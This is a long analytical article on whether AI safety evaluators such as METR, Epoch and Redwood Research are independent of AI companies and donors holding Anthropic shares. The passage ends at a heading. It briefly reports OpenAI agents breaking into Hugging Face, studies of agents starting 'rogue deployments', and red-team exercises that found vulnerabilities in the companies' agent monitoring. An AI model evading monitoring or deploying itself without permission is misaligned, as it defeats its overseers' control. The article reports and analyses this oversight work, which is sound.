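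A contractor drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling any of the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

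Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected to Epoch concealing OpenAI's funding and access to the solutions, but not to the arrangement itself.

Others worried about what OpenAI could do with the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on them. When a reader urged him to get this in writing, a contributor doubted it would help, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had complied.

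OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model on them and keeping the best. If ten versions each had a 20% chance of solving any given problem, and their results were independent, the best of the ten would score nearly 24% on 300 problems on average. That gain is far too small to explain a rise from 2% to 25%. The critics did not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

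When OpenAI announced o3's score, however, Epoch could not check it independently. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that Epoch already had a holdout set, meaning problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing one. He thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

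Epoch chose a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Fifty problems are enough to detect a greatly inflated score, since a model that can solve 25% of such problems should get 12 or 13 right, and one that can solve 2% should get about one. They are too few to detect slight inflation, because the 95% confidence interval around a result of 25% would run from roughly 13% to 37%.

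OpenAI had control over some of the five decisions that a firewall can protect. It held the data and controlled when the public learned about its role, but it could not stop Epoch from publishing scores. Secrecy about OpenAI's payment caused the scandal, even though the sum was probably modest. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, whereas Coefficient gave Epoch $4.1 million in April 2024 alone.

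Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It has also found other funding for FrontierMath. It lists $70,000 from Coefficient in March 2025 for improvements, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences that December for a pilot set of unsolved problems. But it still works for companies whose systems it tests. Its 2026 projects include an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind system on the benchmark. Its promises would allow a client to own the problems Epoch uses to test that client's models, as long as Epoch disclosed it.

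### What Coefficient Giving requires of its staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of the relationships and financial interests that could affect this work, and to update it at least once a year. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the staff member financially.

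For example, an investigator's close friend might run an evaluator that is applying for $2 million. The investigator must make sure that her manager and everyone else who approves the grant know about the friendship from the start. Coefficient's lawyers then consult its leaders and recommend what to do. Telling the approvers may be enough, or Coefficient may bring in an independent reviewer or have the investigator withdraw.

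Coefficient's decisions about recusal depend partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so a friendship that would lead to recusal in a large team might not in a small one. The FDA's waivers work similarly, but Coefficient, unlike the FDA, normally keeps its decisions private.

Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee and get approval before accepting outside pay. Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers instead. Staff can't trade on inside information or trade shares in companies on a restricted list. As Coefficient summarises it, this rule limits trading but not ownership, so a new employee could apparently keep shares bought earlier. An investigator would still have to list any that might create a conflict.

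These rules are fairly thorough for employees, but they define a conflict as a clash between a person's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. The published summary has no rule about shares owned by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing disclosures

When Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, it used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* from that time, it generally stopped doing so in August 2017 and removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant.

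Open Philanthropy explained that its views on what information was important to share had changed, and that it thought some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It still required staff to disclose relationships internally. It didn't want to rule out every grantee an investigator knew, because it would have missed some of its best opportunities.

A grant from earlier that year shows the kind of disclosure readers could lose. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher. Amodei also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky.

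Amodei and his sister Daniela later became vice-presidents at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic. The engagement therefore became relevant to many more questions about AI funding, though some readers in 2017 might have considered it a private matter. People could trace the connection partly because Open Philanthropy had published it.

Critics pointed out that under the new policy, Open Philanthropy could make another grant with equally close ties and never tell the public. They also objected that staff with a conflict did not automatically have to withdraw. Defenders replied that it was unfair to discuss people's relationships in public without their consent.

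One advantage of the internal system over disclosures in medical journals is that it informs people who can change or reject a grant. But those people all work for the same funder, and outsiders, including a second funder that relies on Coefficient's judgment, can't check how they handled a conflict. When members of a smaller grantmaker in the field discussed their own policy, one agreed with Open Philanthropy's reluctance to require recusal but wanted to keep disclosing conflicts openly.

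Coefficient could protect most of its staff's privacy by publishing only the type of tie and how it handled it. A grant page might read: "One investigator has a close family tie to a senior employee of this organisation. A colleague without that tie assessed the application." In a small field, some readers would guess the names, but they would still learn much less about anyone's private life than Open Philanthropy disclosed in March 2017.

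### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a group of outside recommenders to help choose its grants. In at least one past round, the recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not give the applicant money.

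This kind of recusal suits a small field. The fund let each recommender support different applicants, so if one recommender was recused, any other who liked the applicant could still fund it. On a panel that decides by majority vote, an applicant can lose if its best-informed supporter is recused.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a second set of advisers that the company running the fund's grant process added in 2026. The company invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and asked each for its opinion of 30 to 35 proposed grants. It can ignore their opinions, although it admits it initially gave recommenders the impression that the panel could veto grants. Four of the nine organisations, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, agreed to be named.

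These advisers may be judging groups that compete with them for the same money, and the company describes no recusal rule for them. Outsiders cannot check the five unnamed organisations for conflicts. To let the organisations speak freely, the company tells recommenders only how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but it may show the fund's donors how each organisation answered. An organisation that hopes for another grant might hesitate to oppose a project it thinks Jaan Tallinn favours.

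### The published rules side by side

None of the five organisations' published policies above specifically covers a donor's shares in an AI company. METR's comes closest, because METR promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its reports and could decide that a donor's shares are such a conflict.

| Organisation | Disclosure | Recusal | Limits on money or trading | Does it cover a donor's own holdings? |
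|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Unmitigated conflicts, in each company assessment | None in its public summary | No AI company money; no gifts from frontier AI company employees or at their direction | Only if METR treats them as an unmitigated conflict |
| Apollo Research | None stated | Staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation | No fees that depend on results; no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | No |
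| Epoch AI | Larger gifts and contracts; industry sponsorship and access to data | None stated | Seeks full editorial independence; may own AI stocks | No |
| Coefficient Giving | Internal lists of staff relationships and interests | Possible after legal review; an independent reviewer is an alternative | Staff can't trade restricted shares | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Names four of nine advisory organisations | Recommenders, in at least one past round; none stated for advisory organisations | None stated | No |

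## Is METR independent of Anthropic's investors?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access. These "embedded evaluators" would check safety practices and report incidents. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Amodei suggested METR for the job in a letter that also called for a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR the same month.

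On 14 September, Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. Protos reported on the post when it had nearly 5 million views, but did not check whether it was true. The New York Post also reported on personal and professional ties between the people involved.

Public records don't support Bass's central claim that METR depends on Anthropic shares for its money, but they do show smaller ties to people who invested in Anthropic. METR's donor list gives names but no amounts, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much those ties matter.

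### Bass's argument

Bass says Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they make up most of the portfolio. He calls Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network of organisations that includes METR. He argues that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too, so METR can't risk publishing anything that would stop the shares from rising.

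He doesn't claim that anyone told METR what to write. His complaint is about circumstances, as a complaint about a conflict of interest should be. But the circumstances have to exist, and the evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Documented |
| The shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unsupported in September; possible since Anthropic's IPO |
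| The shares pay for Coefficient Giving's grants | Disputed |
| Good Ventures or Coefficient funds METR | Documented for 2022; unsupported since |
| Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, helps to fund METR | Documented, but apparently small |
| METR depends on money tied to Anthropic shares | Unsupported |
| METR's findings could move the share price enough to matter to its donors | Unsupported |

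### The Moskovitz and Tuna shares

Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Protos. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million and later put it at up to 0.8% of the company. Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising round valued the company at $965 billion (Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026)). At that valuation, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the most the stake could have been worth. If the couple gave away 0.4%, the stake would have been worth $3.9 billion.

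Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This confirms that the foundation holds Anthropic shares and answers any suggestion that he stood to get richer. The foundation still has a conflict of interest, because it can make more grants if the shares gain value, and its leaders presumably want that.

The evidence that Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio is much weaker. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but lists private investments only in broad categories and doesn't name Anthropic. If everything else the foundation owned was worth $10.1 billion, a $7.7 billion stake would have been 43% of the total. The stake would exceed half the total once Anthropic was worth more than about $1.26 trillion. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it above that, so Bass's claim may since have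 come true if the foundation holds close to the maximum 0.8% and hasn't sold.

Even 43% is a lot to have in one company. Stuckler and colleagues would have placed it much nearer to the Kellogg Foundation's stake in Kellogg than to the Gates Foundation's stake in McDonald's. But if Anthropic had gone bankrupt, Good Ventures would have survived with about $10 billion.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, objected that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Coefficient and Good Ventures are legally separate organisations, so he is right, but the distinction matters less economically because a rise in the value of Good Ventures' shares could leave Coefficient with more to spend.

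Berger also told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That has been fair so far, because nearly all of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014 came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. It may become less accurate if the foundation starts selling Anthropic shares to pay for grants.

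### Does the money reach METR?

METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient among its donors. Those it does name include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled funds. Bass's main post doesn't give a figure for any payment from Good Ventures to METR.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a June 2026 article, reports that Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team. If this is the 2022 grant that METR describes as firewalled, METR has at least acknowledged it. The article is otherwise very critical of how AI safety groups get their money, but it reports that METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient's funding.

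Bass also refers to METR's "parent organizations", but METR has none. It became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

Money from Moskovitz could still reach METR through an intermediary. METR's list ends with "many others", so it isn't complete. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz now helps to finance, and from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, also provided about $17 million for METR's work in 2024 (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). Any of these three could pass some of his money to METR, but that doesn't show that any of them has.

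The link through Tallinn is better documented. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An observer can attend board meetings but can't vote, so Tallinn has some access to the company as well as a financial interest in it. The size of his current stake is unclear. He has also financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since it began.

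Anthropic's announcement of the 2021 round also named Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an investor. He co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's named donors. If he has kept his shares, this is a more direct link between an Anthropic investor and METR than the one through Good Ventures. How much the link matters depends heavily on the size of the gift, which METR's list doesn't give.

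### How much of METR's budget is at stake?

METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, a large increase. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had suggested that each of its three main areas of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in all.

Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading because the commitments may cover several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

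The $752,000 attributed to Tallinn's fund would be 1.1% of the $71 million, although the two figures may cover different periods. Adding all of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant brings the total to about $2.25 million, or 3.2%. METR could lose that much without changing its plans.

Anthropic's investors would have had to promise about $35 million to supply half of the new commitments. METR's list doesn't rule this out, since one donor might have promised $20 million and might own shares in Anthropic. But Bass needs evidence that this happened, and nobody has produced any. METR could settle the question by publishing how much each large donor promised.

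A conflict like the one Bass describes is easier to document at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on two investigations of OpenAI in 2026. Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW. A grant like that can matter a great deal to Redwood. Its tax filings show that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

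Redwood's main funder therefore gets most of its money from a foundation that owns shares in OpenAI's biggest rival. This gives Redwood a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas Bass worries that METR is too kind to Anthropic. When METR and Redwood publish together, readers should know about Redwood's funding even if METR gets none from the same source.

Donors' dependence on AI shares could also grow. TNW points out that much of the next wave of philanthropy will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall in AI companies' value would cut the money available for checking their work. METR is partly protected because it refuses gifts from those companies' employees, but it would still be exposed if the pooled funds that support it came to rely on such gifts.

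### Could METR's findings move the share price?

A foundation with $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares would lose $385 million if the price fell by 5%. That is more than five times what METR raised in six months. If METR could cause such a fall, the foundation would have a strong financial interest in what METR wrote.

Bass offers no example of METR's work having that effect. Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, so its shares had no daily market price to react to METR's earlier reviews. Investors also care about things other than safety, such as revenue and the cost of computing power. A finding that led customers to leave or a regulator to block a model could hurt the price, but a technical criticism of one chapter in a risk report probably wouldn't.

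An alarming finding might even raise the price, because a model that can do serious harm can probably also do valuable work. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. This was embarrassing for Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown, but an investor could easily see it as good news.

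Bass relies on both effects. He says METR can't risk harming Anthropic, but also that fear of AI creates hype for Anthropic's models and makes regulation that suits the company more likely. He accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient does fund, of spreading that fear. The two claims are compatible if evaluators exaggerate the dangers of AI in general but judge Anthropic leniently. This is the most plausible version of his argument, and METR's record provides a partial test of it.

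### Personal ties

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. These ties connect Anthropic with Coefficient's past leadership, but they connect it with METR only if Coefficient is paying METR or influencing someone who does. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

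METR has direct ties to Anthropic through its staff. Joe Benton joined METR from Anthropic shortly before the dispute, according to Xataka. Other staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR also lists Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist when Redwood and METR investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer.

Hiring from AI companies is hard to avoid. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes METR's struggle to find enough researchers. People who have worked inside a company also know where its safety procedures are likely to be weak, but they may have friends there or hope to go back.

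Any METR staff who used to work at Anthropic may own shares in it. When Anthropic let people sell up to $6 billion of its shares in February 2026, both current and former employees could take part, according to Transformer. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but that rule limits who can donate, not what METR's staff can own. There is no public evidence that anyone who reviewed Anthropic for METR held its shares.

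METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has said she sold all her equity in the company to reduce "real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement not to disparage the company, though she later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Such agreements can give a former employer influence over an evaluator that a list of donors would not reveal.

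### How METR has treated Anthropic

METR says it published four assessments of Anthropic's work in the eleven months before Bass's post and three in the two months after it. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is the clearest evidence against Bass's argument, because METR publicly questioned a safety claim that Anthropic wanted people to believe. The review came out in the middle of the six months in which METR raised $71 million, so it evidently didn't deter donors as a group.

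In October, METR reviewed the discussion of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) in Anthropic's August report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. On 5 November, METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, a subject it had also covered in May. Both reviews appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when criticism could have been especially costly.

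METR has also tested OpenAI in much the same way. In October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they also found new vulnerabilities. Finding problems at both companies is only weak evidence that METR isn't protecting Anthropic, because the two systems may differ in quality and one exercise at each company is far too little to reveal a modest bias.

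Critical findings are evidence of independence because an evaluator under pressure is less likely to publish them, and the evidence is stronger when that difference is larger. Suppose an independent evaluator would criticise a weak risk report 90% of the time, and a compromised one 45% of the time. One critical review should then raise a reader's estimate that METR is independent from 50% to about 67%. More critical reviews should raise it further, but each would add less than the first if the same people wrote them under the same pressures.

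The 45% is above zero because even a compromised evaluator has reason to criticise. One that approved everything would soon lose its credibility, and with it much of its value to the company. Its safest course would be to criticise the methods and accept the main conclusion. METR's October review fits that pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the methods were weak and the risk was low. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what METR would have written with different donors.

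SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, raises a similar question because Tallinn is its main funder. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5 but still consistently ranks the company first. The lower score suggests that Tallinn's money doesn't buy approval, though a suspicious reader could see the ranking as a sign of bias. Anthropic may also rank first simply because its safety practices are the best of a poor group.

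METR's criticism of Anthropic is also weak evidence of whether donors' beliefs influence METR, because a donor who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may welcome such criticism. METR's record counts against the claim that it protects Anthropic's share price, but it can't show that METR would be equally willing to publish a finding that its donors' fears were exaggerated.

### What medical rules would require

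If METR's reviewers had to follow the rules for American medical researchers, the strictest rules would apply to staff who had recently worked at Anthropic. Under Subpart F, anyone who had left within the past year would have to report their Anthropic pay, since almost any salary would exceed the threshold. They would also have to list the job on the medical journals' form for 36 months after leaving.

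A METR researcher who owned Anthropic shares would need to do more than disclose them. If METR followed the FDA's rules for advisers, a researcher with more than $50,000 of Anthropic stock would ordinarily have to sell it or stay out of reviews of the company. Recusal is practical because METR has other researchers who could take over.

Tallinn's support calls for disclosure but probably not recusal. Subpart F would not cover it or other grants to an employer. On the journals' form, METR would name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but would not have to explain that Tallinn finances the fund, invested in Anthropic and observes Anthropic's board. METR should add those facts to each review of Anthropic, along with the fund's share of METR's budget. If that share is around 1%, asking METR to withdraw would remove a skilled evaluator for very little gain. If Schmidt still has a stake in Anthropic,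 the same goes for a small gift from Schmidt Sciences, but if the gift supplied a quarter of METR's budget, a reviewer with no money from Anthropic's investors should check the work.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant is now too old for the 36-month section of the journals' form, although METR would still have to list it if it helped pay for the review. Money that Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund is recent enough for that section. METR may not know how much of its grant comes from him, but it could ask the fund.

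Under the law on FDA advisers, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei would restrict him but not METR. Her stake in Anthropic would keep him off any panel judging the company. By the same logic, he should have no part in any decision by Coefficient to fund an organisation that reviews Anthropic. METR's researchers would have nothing to declare unless one of them had a close relationship with him or Amodei.

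MIT's *Policy and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2017) gives researchers a rule for unclear cases: "When in doubt-disclose." It also adds together everything a researcher receives from a single entity, such as fees, travel and equity. METR could similarly add what Tallinn gives directly to what he gives through funds. It could publish the total without a new policy, because it already promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its reports on companies.

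## What independence do AI companies and governments require of outside evaluators?

An evaluator whose donors had no stake in AI would still need permission from AI companies to test their unreleased models. Dependence on companies for access is harder to reduce than dependence on a donor, because another foundation can replace a lost grant, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's unreleased models. An evaluator that works with four companies can keep operating if one withdraws access, but the loss is a serious problem if it is writing a report on that company.

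Where no law gives evaluators a right of access, the company sets the terms. METR conducted its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations and said that nobody should consider either model "audited". Evaluators can publish much more now, but they have made concessions to do so.

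### What METR accepted in return for access

In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a lot of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what METR could disclose. METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them very hard to stop.

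The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, because METR previously had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. But a company could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and dropped out.

Letting companies withdraw after seeing their assessments is like letting a drug company decide whether to publish a trial after seeing the results. Suppose 25 of every 100 companies would receive a damaging assessment, and 15 of those 25 would withdraw. Of the 85 companies left, 10 would have damaging assessments, or about 12%. Readers would think the problem was about half as common as it was.

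The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

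A careful researcher might drop such a claim anyway, but METR might have kept equally weak claims that were favorable to the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

METR had less freedom in its investigation of OpenAI that summer. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The investigation was planned as a two-day visit but took six days over three visits, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

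OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about one week in July. The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators had little time, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and in at least one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

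Critics objected that the seven questions left out why the agents had behaved this way and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators back.

METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. They also said that worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced them. An evaluator could have this worry even if it never wanted to work with OpenAI again, and no donor can remove it.

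Readers can better judge a company's influence on a report if they can see the earlier draft. When Anthropic planned changes to the risk report that METR had criticised in May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Publishing both versions takes an evaluator very little work, although confidential material may sometimes prevent it.

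### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

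On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms. It said evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Its three tiers give them different amounts of the last two:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | None |
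| Third | Similar to an employee's | Same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic may share the architecture in special cases. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove information in "narrow, predefined categories". METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

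METR's right to complain about redactions is useful because an unreasonable one could embarrass Anthropic. But readers still won't see the missing evidence, and METR has to be willing to criticise a company that can withdraw its access.

For METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two companies really differ or the researchers measured different things.

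The redaction terms for this project were broader than those Anthropic had announced in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same project, says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR still disagreed with Anthropic in part. It accepted that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

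Hidden evidence matters more in AI than in accounting. An auditor can keep a company's invoices confidential because readers know which accounting standards she applied. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. If readers can't see the evidence and there is no agreed standard, they have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so its donors, friendships and need for access matter more.

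### Who passes Anthropic's independence test?

Anthropic bars evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally, but the rule doesn't mention evaluators' donors. The hypothetical evaluator would pass even if its main foundation donor owned Anthropic shares. The test therefore doesn't cover the September dispute over METR's donors.

"Operationally dependent" is also unclear. METR's embedded team uses Anthropic's offices, computers and models, so it depends on Anthropic for nearly everything it needs for this work. Anthropic presumably means that an evaluator should be able to keep operating without Anthropic's support. METR could, though it would lose the embedded project.

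METR has tightened its own rules on staff. It disclosed that one co-author of the November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Mother Jones reports that METR's updated conflict-of-interest policy would now require that person to step aside. METR also said that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time. These are sensible protections against personal conflicts, but they don't address conflicts involving donors.

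Accenture, a consulting firm, meets Anthropic's test less clearly. Anthropic is paying it directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, which involves Accenture's AI business, Faculty. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic says governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Accenture is so large that these fees probably don't make it financially dependent on Anthropic. But it also helps clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the model.

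Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while it establishes a working relationship with them. The company wants to know that a new evaluator can keep secrets before giving it more freedom. Until then, Anthropic can choose a firm, pay it and approve what it publishes, so readers have little reason to treat the firm's report as independent.

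The prospect of promotion between tiers also gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the review, according to NDTV. SecureBio's staff may not intend to be lenient, but their position is much like that of a grantee whose funder will decide on renewal after reading the report.

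A shared fund could pay evaluators so that they don't take money directly from the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and supply the first capital. Since the Forum's board is made up of AI company employees, somebody else would need to choose the evaluators. A company that disliked the choice could still refuse them access to its models unless it had agreed to it in advance.

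### The terms evaluators want

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could be especially valuable because an engineer who thinks a safety test was rushed may not say so in front of a colleague, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work.

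Companies and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would leave an evaluator dependent on a single company for embedded work. Pham-Kanter's study of FDA advisers suggests that working with several rivals is safer.

METR keeps its embedded team separate instead. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets while letting METR work with Anthropic's rivals, but it means fewer colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

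More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in which evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. OpenAI took a similar position in September. It wanted companies and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing. Evaluators would control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, while companies would protect sensitive information. The duty to disclose conflicts could cover a donor's shares if the company and the evaluator agreed to interpret it that way.

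The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, has used a narrower idea of independence. Its technical report on outside assessments says that these assessments can add "robust methodological independence" where appropriate (Frontier Model Forum (2025)). An evaluator that designs its own tests can have this kind of independence even if a company pays for the tests and decides whether anyone else sees the results.

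Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same terms. If four evaluators insist on publishing freely and a fifth doesn't, a company can choose the fifth. METR says its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Such a standard works best if no capable evaluator will accept weaker terms.

Technical measures can also protect an evaluator's independence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the prompts an outside evaluator used to test its model. This arrangement would have prevented much of the argument over FrontierMath, where OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. But Google still has to agree to the test, and hiding the prompts doesn't guarantee that the evaluator can publish the results.

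### What laws and codes require

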